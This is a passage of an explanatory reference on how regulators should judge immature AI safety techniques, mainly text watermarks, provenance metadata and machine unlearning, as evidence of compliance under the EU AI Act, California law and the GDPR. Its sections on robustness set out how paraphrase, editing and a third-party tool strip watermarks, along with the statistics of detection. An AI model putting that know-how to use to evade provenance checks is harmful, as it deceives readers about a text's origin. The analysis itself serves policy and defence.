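# How regulators should treat immature safety techniques cited as evidence of compliance

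## What makes a safety technique immature, and how does it become evidence of compliance?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on technical measures. For example, a company may add a hidden signal to machine-made text to meet a requirement that such text be recognisable, or change a trained model to meet a requirement to erase a person's data. These measures are safety techniques, and evidence of compliance is whatever a company gives a regulator to show that it has met a requirement. A technique is immature when independent tests have not shown that it has its claimed effect under the conditions in which the law relies on it.

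In October 2026, OpenAI announced an invisible watermark for text that ChatGPT writes in the European Union, where the AI Act has required providers to mark generated content since August. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, the detector finds the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words, but in only 17% after a quarter of the words change. OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". If the company told a regulator that its text carries a watermark, the statement would be true, but the regulator would still have to decide what it proves.

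### The techniques and their errors

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several candidates would do. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an explanation from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about cold weather. Ordinarily a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it, and anyone who holds the key can later check whether the choices fit. The watermark can't be added where only one word is right, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Computer code and lightly proofread text carry little signal because they also leave the model few choices.

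Detection is therefore a statistical judgement. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) examined ten watermarking schemes, including KGW. In KGW, the key and the preceding token select a "green list" of tokens, which the model then favours, and the detector counts green tokens. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green. An unmarked text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones by chance, and roughly one such text in a hundred will contain 117 or more. A detector that reports a watermark at 117 or more green tokens has a false positive rate, the share of unmarked items wrongly reported as marked, of about 1%. At 400 tokens the threshold for the same rate is 224, or 56% green instead of 58.5%, so a fainter pattern is enough. OpenAI's scheme differs from KGW, but its detection rate, the share of marked items that it recognises, also rises with length, to about 95% at 400 tokens. The 1% figure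 for KGW depends on the assumption that the green lists for different contexts are independent of one another.

The detection rate and the false positive rate mean little apart. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 essays written by people and 1,000 with a watermark. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 800 watermarked essays and 100 human ones, so one accusation in nine is wrong. If the detection rate is only 17%, it flags 170 watermarked essays and the same 100 human ones, so more than a third of the accusations are wrong.

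Provenance metadata, by contrast, is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the content was made. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy records that use the common standard, C2PA. A missing record therefore proves nothing, and OpenAI's public checking tool gives no definite result when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark.

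Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find and delete a single record among a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as they could in a database. The developer either retrains without the data or alters the existing model to approximate that result. Some researchers also use the word for suppression, which stops a model from producing certain outputs and may leave the parameters unchanged.

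Robustness is how far a technique keeps working when conditions change or someone tries to defeat it. It is meaningful only with a threat model, which states who might try to defeat the technique and with what access, skill and money. For watermarks, at least two kinds of attacker matter, those who want to remove a mark and those who want to forge one, perhaps to falsely attribute a malicious text to a provider. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found that defending against one kind of attacker makes it harder to defend against the other. A mark that survives heavy editing also survives when a forger rewrites the text to say something vile, and a signature that nobody can forge is easy to remove.

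### From the harm to the evidence

Evidence of compliance is the result of three steps, any of which can fail even if the others succeed. Legislators respond to a harm with a duty, a company chooses a technique to meet the duty, and the company then offers evidence about the technique. For generated text, the harm is that people are deceived about where content comes from. The duty, in Article 50(2) of the AI Act, is that outputs be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technique is watermarking, and the evidence might be a set of detection rates.

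The duty may be poorly suited to the harm. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the law scholar Lilian Edwards (2026) doubts the value of labelling duties in general, expecting ordinary people to comply and unscrupulous people to evade them. A mark also helps readers only if they can check for it, so a provider could mark every sentence correctly without helping a deceived reader. Both OpenAI and Anthropic currently restrict their text detectors to approved applicants. Scott Aaronson, the former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal started this family of watermarks, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detection tools, according to Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*.

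The technique may also fail to fulfil the duty. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer that removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from its training data and retrains the model. The new model may still produce images very like Spiderman, because generative models generalise beyond their training data. In that case, the developer has met a duty to stop using the images but not a duty to stop producing lookalikes.

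The evidence may also concern something other than the effect at issue. With large models, it is computationally infeasible to measure directly how closely an unlearned model matches one retrained without the data. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) points out that researchers instead use proxies, such as accuracy scores or attacks that try to infer whether a record was in the training set. A model can score well on a proxy even if the data still influences it in a way the proxy misses. Large evaluations can have the same problem. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Google evaluated its SynthID-Text watermark on nearly twenty million live responses. That experiment compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers, so it provides strong evidence that the mark does not spoil the text, but none that it survives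 editing.

### Installed, effective, durable

"Our text is watermarked" can mean that the firm has installed the technique, that the technique works, or that it will keep working. Each claim needs different evidence, and a regulator who receives proof of one can easily accept all three.

Installation is the easiest to check, given a detector and a sample of outputs, but the result can depend on the model and the customer's settings. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the settings that control how the model samples words. OpenAI leaves the watermark off for customers who use its programming interface, unless they turn it on.

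Whether a watermark works depends on how often detectors recognise it in specified content after specified edits. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports a small test of this. The researchers marked five outputs in each of four media with systems from Google and Meta, then applied routine changes: paraphrase and summary for text, a new playback speed or added noise for audio and video, and compression or noise for images. For text and audio, the detectors recognised 9 of the 10 original outputs but only 1 of the 20 altered ones. For images and video, they recognised all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 altered versions. An inspector who checked only unaltered outputs would have passed all four systems. Twenty outputs are too few to estimate rates precisely, but a gap that wide is hard to put down to chance.

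A claim that a safety technique is durable is a prediction, and attackers can prove it wrong. Anthropic explained its text watermark in August 2026, and by late that month a developer, Guillaume Meyer, had released a tool that he says removes it. Edwards does not think that such a tool puts Anthropic in breach, because the Act requires robustness only "as far as this is technically feasible". That seems legally right. But any tests that a firm ran before such a tool appeared were done under conditions that no longer hold, so the firm needs to repeat them. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want audits before deployment, at intervals afterwards, and again after any successful attack.

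### How a technique enters a rule

The questions a regulator can ask about a technique depend partly on who has already endorsed it. Sometimes a legal text names the technique. Executive Order 14110, which the United States issued in 2023 and the next administration rescinded in 2025, explicitly mentioned watermarking. When a binding rule names a technique, its drafters have in effect accepted that the technique works, and inspectors tend to ask only whether the firm has installed it.

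In other cases the law requires a result, and a code or standard recognises a technique as a way to reach it. Article 50(2), for example, prescribes no particular technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary companion to the Act, calls for an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Other regimes presume that a firm complies if it follows a recognised standard, unless someone shows otherwise. How much the recognition is worth as evidence then depends on what the standard's drafters knew.

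A firm may also offer a technique on its own initiative. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased but does not mention machine unlearning. Researchers proposed unlearning as a way to honour this right in trained models, though Bogen and colleagues stress that lawyers still dispute how far, if at all, the right applies to them. In such cases only the firm has vouched for the technique, so the regulator has to assess it from the beginning.

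Techniques move between these routes. Google put SynthID-Text into its Gemini products in 2024, before the EU's marking duty applied. Two years later, the European code made text watermarking a commitment for its signatories, which gave the technique legal standing even though it still had no agreed benchmark.

### A working test of maturity

Regulators do use the idea of maturity. The European Commission's code records that forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in content that has lost its marks, was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. The same code calls for watermarks in free-form text while conceding that they may be less reliable there. A more explicit test would make such judgements easier to compare. The following one is this reference's own and comes from no statute or standard. A technique is mature, for a given duty, to the extent that:

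1. someone has defined the claimed property in terms that a measurement could refute;
2. parties independent of the firm have tested it under realistic conditions;
3. those tests have established its error rates, of both kinds, for the content in question;
4. testers have tried in earnest to defeat it, under a stated threat model;
5. an agreed benchmark lets outsiders compare techniques and repeat the comparison later.

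Text watermarks meet these conditions only in part. Anthropic has said publicly that its mark survives light editing, but has not quantified "light". Nemecek and colleagues find the same gap in the law. California and the EU both require durable marks, but no statute, standard or code yet specifies how much degradation is acceptable. Independent testing has begun, but OpenAI's detector is not public, so *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* relied on a reconstruction based on the company's technical report. The published error rates vary by subject, and OpenAI concedes that detection is "substantially lower" where the wording is less flexible, as in mathematics. Attack research exists, but under the European code each signatory decides which malicious behaviour counts as a plausible threat, even though it is the firm being assessed. Academic benchmarks also exist, such as MarkMyWords for text, but no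 regulator has adopted one to measure compliance.

The fourth condition requires a known result against a realistic opponent. Theorists have proved that no watermark can withstand an attacker with unlimited resources, so a test that required this would fail every candidate. The test concerns how much people know about a technique, not how well it performs. If independent testers had shown that a watermark catches 60% of lightly edited news articles, it would be mature for that claim, and a regulator could then decide whether 60% satisfies the duty. A firm can therefore sometimes make a technique more mature by claiming less for it.

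Experts disagree about how well text marking works. Puccetti concludes that current techniques are effective, robust and reliable with a few weaknesses, a much more favorable assessment than OpenAI gives of its own product, but also finds that no single method meets all the requirements at once. Part of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the mark is specified.

### Mature for which duty?

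A developer can use a text watermark today to keep its own output out of its next training set. The passages are often long, few people have an interest in disguising them, and wrongly discarding 1% of human writing does little harm. A university that wants to discipline a student needs the same detector to be far more reliable, because the student has every reason to paraphrase and a false positive could end a career. The reliability of signed metadata also depends on its use. It reliably confirms that an intact file came from the holder of the signing key, but it is close to useless for finding AI images that people have shared as screenshots.

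Unlearning gives the clearest legal example. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and a developer might try to reach it by making a model unlearn mislabelled records. Marino and colleagues argue that this use needs no guarantee that every trace of the records has gone. The technique works if accuracy rises to the required level, which a regulator can verify with an ordinary accuracy test, even if the developer found only some of the bad records (though some studies suggest that partial removal can backfire). But a person who has asked for their medical history to be erased is owed the removal of those traces, and an accuracy score doesn't show whether any remain.

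## What do watermarking laws demand, and do current watermarks deliver it?

On 2 August 2026, laws in the European Union and California began to require AI companies to mark the content their systems generate. Both laws require durable marks, but only as far as is "technically feasible". To apply either law, a regulator has to know what the available techniques can do, and for text in particular there is little public evidence.

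### The duty in Article 50(2)

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their outputs. Their marking techniques must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the limitations of each type of content, the cost, and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". The last phrase is a state-of-the-art clause, which ties a duty to the best generally accepted technique of the day.

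Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, conclude that the duty to mark AI-generated content falls on whoever offers a system under their own name, not on the developer of the underlying model. A small company that builds an image app on someone else's model must therefore make sure the images carry a mark. Free and open-source systems get no exemption. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

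The feasibility clause sets no minimum level of performance. A provider using the best affordable technique would seem to comply even if that technique recognised only a fifth of edited passages, while a provider whose technique recognised half might not comply if a competitor's affordable technique recognised four fifths. The duty is therefore largely comparative, and an authority that wants to enforce it needs results for different techniques on the same content after the same edits.

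Systems that came to market after 2 August 2026 had to comply with the duty at once, while older ones had until 2 December. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, attributes the extra four months to the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, and points out that most of the chatbots and image generators people used last summer fall into the older group. OpenAI could therefore announce its text watermark in October without having missed the deadline for ChatGPT.

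### What the European code adds

The European Commission's code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, turns the Article's four requirements into commitments for the companies that sign it. The code names two marking techniques, although Nemecek and colleagues write that it names none. Signatories must attach digitally signed metadata to any content whose format can carry it, and they must embed an imperceptible watermark. The code requires both because, in the drafters' view, no single technique yet meets all four requirements. It leaves the choice of algorithm open.

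A PDF or Word file can carry metadata, so it needs both metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, the raw characters that someone pastes into a message, can't carry metadata, so the watermark is its only layer. The code exempts "very short text", and its 200-token threshold for free-form text (about 150 words) excludes most social media posts. A company may also keep logs of its outputs or fingerprints (compact descriptions that it can later match against a suspect file), but these aren't enough on their own.

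Measures 3.1 to 3.4 then define the four requirements. Under Measure 3.1, a marking solution is effective when people can access and understand the detection results. The code attaches "no quantitative evaluation metric" to this measure, so a company can call its watermark "effective" in the code's sense without having a detection rate to report. A study of text marking for the European Commission, dated May 2026, had defined effectiveness as how well a technique distinguishes AI-generated text from human text, which is much closer to what most readers would expect.

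Measure 3.2 covers detection rates under reliability. Signatories must measure how accurately their detector finds the mark in unaltered content, and how that accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. They must also show low error rates on varied samples, including content that did not come from their own system, but the code doesn't specify how low. Its glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, that covers only false positives, so a detector that never flagged anything would have a perfect score. The rest of Measure 3.2 rules out this reading, but a regulator would be wise to ask explicitly for both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

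Under Measure 3.3, solutions are robust if they "maintain intended performance levels" under attack and after common alterations such as compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrase, and translation into another language and back. Signatories measure robustness with the same metrics as reliability, so the code calls for a detection rate after editing, but it lets each company choose the level to maintain.

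Companies must meet these requirements with all their marking techniques combined, not with each one alone. This makes sense for images, because a screenshot that destroys the metadata may leave the watermark intact. Free-form text has only the watermark, so no other technique can compensate when it fails.

Measure 3.4 addresses the lack of interoperability between watermarks. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hundred companies that all offer the same open model. If each company marks its output with its own key, a reader who wants to check whether a post is AI-generated has to consult a hundred detectors. Common standards exist for signed metadata but not for watermarks, so the code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt a solution. They can support a standard method for routing queries to the right detector, add a public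 signpost to the content that shows which detector to use, join a shared detector, or adopt a comparable solution.

Measure 4.2 requires signatories to test their solutions before release and regularly afterwards, under conditions representative of real use. They may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones emerge, and involving independent experts is optional. One company could therefore report results for 400-token essays after light proofreading, and another for 200-token answers after paraphrase. Both would have followed the code, but an authority could not use their results to tell which watermark was better, which is the comparison the feasibility clause calls for.

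### California, China and India

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, became law in September 2024. AB 853 then delayed the Act's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's requirements start, and added duties for large online platforms and camera makers that begin later. The Act covers providers with more than a million monthly users and applies to images, video and audio but not to text. Providers must offer a public detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

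That sounds stricter than "robust", but the qualification is nearly the same, and the Act does not say how difficult removal must be, or for whom. According to Nemecek and colleagues, industry representatives argued during the AB 853 hearings that provenance data "may degrade or be lost for benign technical reasons" such as compression. If so, a mark that is hard for an attacker to remove can still disappear when someone uploads the file.

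China's approach is more directive. Its Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify their own systems and subject them to audits, although Nemecek and colleagues describe enforcement as uneven. Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels and hidden metadata. India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic media and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata.

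### A worked example

A small calculation shows why length and editing matter so much for text. It uses KGW, the green-list scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023), again with half the vocabulary green.

In unmarked texts of 200 tokens, the number of green ones varies around 100 with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.07. Suppose that the model's preference raises the share of green tokens to 60%, so that a typical marked text has 120. The detector computes

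z = (120 − 100) / √50 = 2.83,

which means that the count is 2.83 standard deviations above what chance would give. For a false positive rate of 1% the threshold is 2.33, so the detector reports a watermark.

Suppose someone then replaces 50 of the 200 tokens without knowing which are green. The remaining 150 contain about 90 green tokens and the 50 new ones about 25, for a total of 115. That gives z = 15 / √50 = 2.12, so the detector misses the watermark even though the model wrote three quarters of the text.

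In practice the damage is greater, because each token also determines the green list for the next one. A token still counts as evidence only if both it and its predecessor are unchanged. If the replacements are randomly placed, about 56% of tokens (0.75 × 0.75) meet that condition. The expected number of green tokens falls to about 111, and z falls to 1.59. In schemes that use the four preceding tokens instead of one, only 24% of the evidence (0.75⁵) survives the same edit.

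Real texts vary around these typical counts, so the detection rate falls between zero and one. The following rates come from the normal approximation, with 60% green tokens and a 1% false positive rate.

| Marked text | Expected green tokens | z | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 120 | 2.83 | 69% |
| 200 tokens, a quarter replaced, only those tokens affected | 115 | 2.12 | 41% |
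| 200 tokens, a quarter replaced, following tokens affected too | 111 | 1.59 | 23% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 240 | 4.00 | 95% |
| 400 tokens, a quarter replaced, following tokens affected too | 222.5 | 2.25 | 46% |

Doubling a text's length makes its watermark much easier to detect, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length while random variation grows only with the square root of length. A stricter limit on false positives makes detection harder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of z = 4, at which only about three in 100,000 unmarked texts would trigger the detector. A 200-token text would then need 129 green tokens, which the marked text in this example would reach only about 11% of the time.

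Whether a watermark survives editing also depends on how many tokens were green to begin with. The same paper considers a marked text of 1,000 tokens and notes that changing 200 of them can remove at most 400 green tokens. If every token was green at the outset, at least 600 remain, which gives a z of 6.3 and is still easy to detect. But a model that always chose green tokens would write some very odd sentences. Users are less likely to notice a weaker preference for green tokens, but it leaves a much smaller margin for detection. A regulator who reads that a watermark "survives the replacement of 20% of tokens" should therefore ask how long the text was and how strongly the model favoured green tokens.

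### What the tests show for text

Commercial watermarks are more elaborate than this. Anthropic's is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, is based on Gumbel-max, a method in which the key assigns random scores that determine the choice among likely tokens. Gumbel-max tends to give identical answers to identical prompts, which users dislike. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) reports that textGrain draws at random from several sets of scores, which makes the mark harder to detect. So a company can weaken its mark for reasons unrelated to evasion, and "technically feasible" presumably has to allow for some loss of detectability. The paper also notes that OpenAI's technical report does not settle which detection method is best once people have edited the text.

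OpenAI's published figures follow the same pattern as the worked example. Its detector caught 80% and 95% of unedited psychology passages, compared with 69% and 95% in the table. The code's duty for free-form text begins just above 200 tokens, and around that length the detector misses about one unedited passage in five.

The 17% detection rate after a quarter of the words were changed is a fall from 80% only if both figures are for passages of the same length, and the table shows how much length matters. The result doesn't suggest that OpenAI's scheme is unusually poor, since the whole family of techniques seems to share this weakness. A simple green-list scheme would detect 23% of 200-token passages after the same amount of editing, and fewer if it used a longer run of preceding tokens.

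OpenAI's figures are self-reported and have two other limits. The 1% false positive rate is a target, not a rate measured on a large and varied collection of human writing. Rijo also reports that OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", including SynthID, but published no numbers for the comparison. Those numbers would be the most useful ones under a comparative duty. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, which should let outsiders make the comparison themselves.

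A correct detection may also prove less than it appears to. According to Anthropic's documentation, a mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, so a person who writes an essay and asks Claude to proofread or translate it can end up with a marked essay. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing, so such a mark goes beyond the legal duty. But a publisher can print a fully AI-written article without a visible label if an editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility. A teacher or employer who treats the mark as proof of authorship will make mistakes that the false positive rate doesn't include, because the detector has worked correctly.

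### What the tests show for images, video and audio

In the small test by Nemecek and colleagues, altered text and audio nearly always escaped detection, while altered images and video rarely did. The results are therefore more informative when broken down by medium.

| Medium | Watermark | Unaltered outputs detected | Altered outputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SynthID-Text (Google) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
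| Audio | AudioSeal (Meta) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images | PixelSeal (Meta) | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video | VideoSeal (Meta) | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

The text watermark did not survive rewriting because the original passages scored so close to the detector's threshold of 0.52. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. Four of the passages scored between 0.520 and 0.527, and the fifth scored 0.505, already below the threshold. A paraphrase or summary by another language model was enough to remove the small margin. Image watermarks had a much larger one. The detector needed to read 58% of the hidden bits correctly, and it read nearly all of them in the original pictures and at least 96% after compression. Images leave more room for a watermark because millions of pixel values can shift slightly without anyone noticing, while a paragraph has only a few hundred words, most of which matter.

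Even if the altered outputs were independent of one another, sampling error would make a result of 1 in 20 compatible with a true detection rate as high as 25%, and 19 in 20 with one as low as 75%. The researchers altered each output in two ways, so there is even less information than the counts suggest. Google does not give outsiders the detection scores for Gemini, so they watermarked text from Gemma, its open model, instead. For images and video, they applied open watermarks published by Meta to other developers' models, because no company exposes the scores of the systems it has deployed. The results therefore concern the techniques more than the products. The researchers also tested images and video against only two routine alterations each, far short of the full list in Measure 3.3, which also includes cropping, rotation, filming a screen and deliberate attacks.

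Still, the difference between media is large enough that regulators should interpret "technically feasible" much more strictly for images than for text. If a provider's image watermark disappeared after ordinary compression, the provider could hardly argue that the state of the art allowed nothing better, because an openly available watermark survived in every case. The audio results are less conclusive because the test covered only one scheme.

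### Who marks, and who can check

A robust technique protects nobody if companies don't use it. Well before the law applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found machine-readable marks in 19 (38%). They made at least two pictures with each system, one from a harmless prompt and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake. They then read the documentation and any public code, inspected the metadata, and ran any openly available detectors.

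The 38% includes 5 systems that marked only some of their images. The other 14, or 28% of all the systems studied, marked consistently. The most common method, used by 12 systems, was metadata, which social media platforms often strip from files automatically. However, the true share of systems with watermarks may be higher than 38%, because the researchers would have missed any secret watermark that had no public detector and wasn't mentioned in the documentation.

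The researchers found marks in 8 of 10 systems from large developers that run their own models, 6 of 15 apps that use another company's model through a paid connection, 2 of 10 systems hosted on Hugging Face, and 3 of 15 apps that sold a model under their own brand without naming its source. Most of the models that the smaller systems acknowledged using came from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Both developers use an open-source watermark with their own models, but the researchers could not find it in many of the apps that relied on them, because someone in the chain had not switched it on or had dropped it. This may be harder to fix than the mathematics of watermarking, since the AI Act places the duty on the company at the end of the chain, which is often small and outside Europe. Only 3 of the 40 systems chosen from search results came from providers in the EU.

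In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined detection, the other half of the duty. They looked at thirteen companies whose products exceeded California's threshold of a million users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Of the detectors they did find, only one correctly identified all the images made by its own company's tool.

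Indicator describes the missing detectors as an apparent breach of current law. The case is stronger under California's Act, which applied immediately, than under the EU's, which gave existing systems until December. What the EU requires also depends on whether a company has signed the code. Indicator counts 82 signatories to the section that includes the promise to build a detector, while other providers need only make their content detectable in some way. The audit's 243 tests were spread across all the tools, leaving too few for each to establish how accurate the detectors are in general. But a detector that misses its own company's unedited images has a more basic fault than one that fails after an attack. That fault is hard to blame on the state of the art, since signed metadata and image watermarks both work well on intact files.

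Few people can check text for a watermark. The code allows companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, until more reliable detectors emerge. This is reasonable because a public detector with many errors would lead to false accusations, and unlimited queries would help people trying to defeat the mark. But Article 50(5) of the Act also requires that people receive clear information no later than their first exposure to the content. Ball calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", since only a detector can read the mark. When the grace period ended on 2 December, Byrne reported that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether text came from their tools.

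The interoperability deadline in February will not by itself solve this, because combining detectors also combines their errors. If a shared service runs a human-written text through Hof's hundred detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one reports a watermark is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. At that setting, a detector would catch the 200-token text in the worked example only about one time in six, down from 69%. A public signpost that directs the reader to one detector avoids most of the problem. Under the code, signposts and query routing are equally acceptable, but they are not equivalent for short texts. An authority should ask for the error rate of the combined system as well as that of each part.

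### Can any watermark be robust?

Better engineering will improve some of these results, but there is a limit in principle. *Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, proves that strong watermarking is impossible under certain assumptions. "Strong" here means that nobody can erase the watermark without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a version of the content is still good. It also assumes that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes will produce a roughly random member of the whole set of good versions. The attacker does not need the secret key or even need to know which scheme the company uses.

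The theorem can apply to attackers with limited resources, though commentators often summarise it as a result about unlimited ones, and Nemecek and colleagues write that robustness against "an unbounded adversary" is provably unattainable. Zhang and colleagues argue that someone with a weaker model than the one that wrote the text can satisfy both assumptions, since judging and adjusting a good answer is easier than producing one. The assumptions are least plausible where very few good versions exist, as with a short proof or a line of code, but such text also leaves hardly any room for a watermark.

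Some watermarks provably survive weaker attackers. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass) belongs to a line of research on watermarks that leave the model's choices statistically unchanged and still survive a limited number of edits, insertions and deletions. These results are consistent with the impossibility proof because they restrict what the attacker may do. They also show that "robust" can have an exact meaning once someone states how much editing the watermark must survive.

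The usual reply to the impossibility result is that a rule need not demand robustness against every adversary. Nemecek and colleagues instead propose a testable requirement that detectors achieve a minimum detection rate after specified alterations, at a fixed, low false positive rate, with stricter limits where the stakes are higher. Their draft scorecard gives full marks for detection only if the rate is at least 95% at a false positive rate of 1%. OpenAI's detector reaches that level on unedited psychology passages of 400 tokens, but not 200.

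The reply is convincing for a student who rewrites a few sentences, or for a picture that loses quality each time someone shares it. It is weaker for organised deception, one of the harms the code cites as a reason for marking. Capable open-weight models are free to download, so someone running a disinformation campaign could plausibly use a second language model to carry out the attack in the theorem. They could also generate the text with an unmarked model from the start, which no improvement in watermarks would prevent. A regulator can reasonably accept evidence that a mark survives specified edits at a specified rate, but should not accept it as proof that the mark will catch people determined to avoid it. In California, the problem is the wording of the statute. If the theorem's assumptions hold for images and sound, as Zhang and colleagues think they do, no watermark can be literally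 "permanent", and the duty depends on what "technically feasible" turns out to mean.

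## What must be deleted once personal data has trained a model?

Data protection laws in Europe and California let people ask a company to delete the personal data it holds about them. If the company has already trained a model on the data, "we have deleted it" can mean that it erased the stored record, removed the record's influence from the model, or destroyed the model. Companies routinely erase stored records, but the law is unsettled on when they must do more. When a company says it has deleted data, the regulator therefore has to find out which of these it did.

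### One request, followed through

Suppose Clara described her epilepsy on a public forum under her own name, and a company copied the forum into the training data for a language model. She now asks the company to erase her data.

The company deletes her posts from its training data and backups. Its later models won't learn from them unless it collects posts from the forum again. But the existing model has not changed. Models memorise some of their training data, so a user who types the first line of a post might still get the rest.

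Deleting the record can also make it harder to find out whether the model memorised it. CNIL, the French data protection authority, suggests in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that a company which still has the training data look for the person there first, and then check whether the model has stored the same details. A company that has already deleted Clara's posts no longer has the text for that check, unless she kept a copy. A regulator should therefore ask whether the company tested the model before deleting the record.

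Next, suppose the company removes the influence of Clara's posts, most reliably by retraining the model from scratch without them. The new model may still associate her with epilepsy if another user quoted her and the quotation stayed in the training data. Anyone who downloaded the old model still has it. A chatbot may also take facts from a web search or a connected database, as CNIL points out, and retraining doesn't remove those. If another company added the database, Clara has to send that company a separate request.

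Destroying the model removes everything it learned from Clara and everyone else. But if the company keeps her posts, it can train another model on them.

### What Article 17 leaves open

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on several grounds. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* lists three examples: the person has withdrawn consent, the company processed the data unlawfully, or the company no longer needs the data. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

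The GDPR does not define erasure. According to the Leiden Law Blog, past decisions have accepted different forms of it, including physically purging data, anonymizing them, and removing a page from search results. The word alone therefore doesn't specify what a company must do to a model.

The AI Act requires watermarking only as far as is "technically feasible", but the right to erasure has no such limit. Article 17 of the GDPR mentions available technology and cost only where a company has made data public and must tell other companies about the request. Companies have to raise arguments about cost elsewhere, for example when someone objects to the use of their data and the company claims an overriding reason to continue, or when an authority decides which order would be proportionate.

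### When does a model contain personal data?

If a model contains no personal data, there is nothing in it to erase. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that large language models contain none. It argued that training turns text into "abstract mathematical representations" that no longer refer to specific people, as Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*. The Danish authority had also assumed in 2023 that a model is not itself personal data. It accepted that attackers can sometimes re-identify people from a model, but regarded this as a data breach, not as proof that the model is personal data.

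In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board reasoned that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though the model holds no separate record of anyone. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

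Some models can't meet this standard, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. For the rest, national authorities decide case by case, and the company must supply the evidence. The EDPB set no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It also described research on extracting training data as "particularly dynamic", so a model that passes this year could fail once someone publishes a better attack. An authority that accepts a claim of anonymity should record which attacks the company tried and expect to reassess the claim.

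When a company has trained a model unlawfully, what it must delete depends largely on whether it can show that the model is now anonymous. If it can, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, although authorities can still act against the original training. If personal data remain in the model, an authority can order the company to erase part of the training data, all of it, or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would be enough.

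### Must erasure reach the model?

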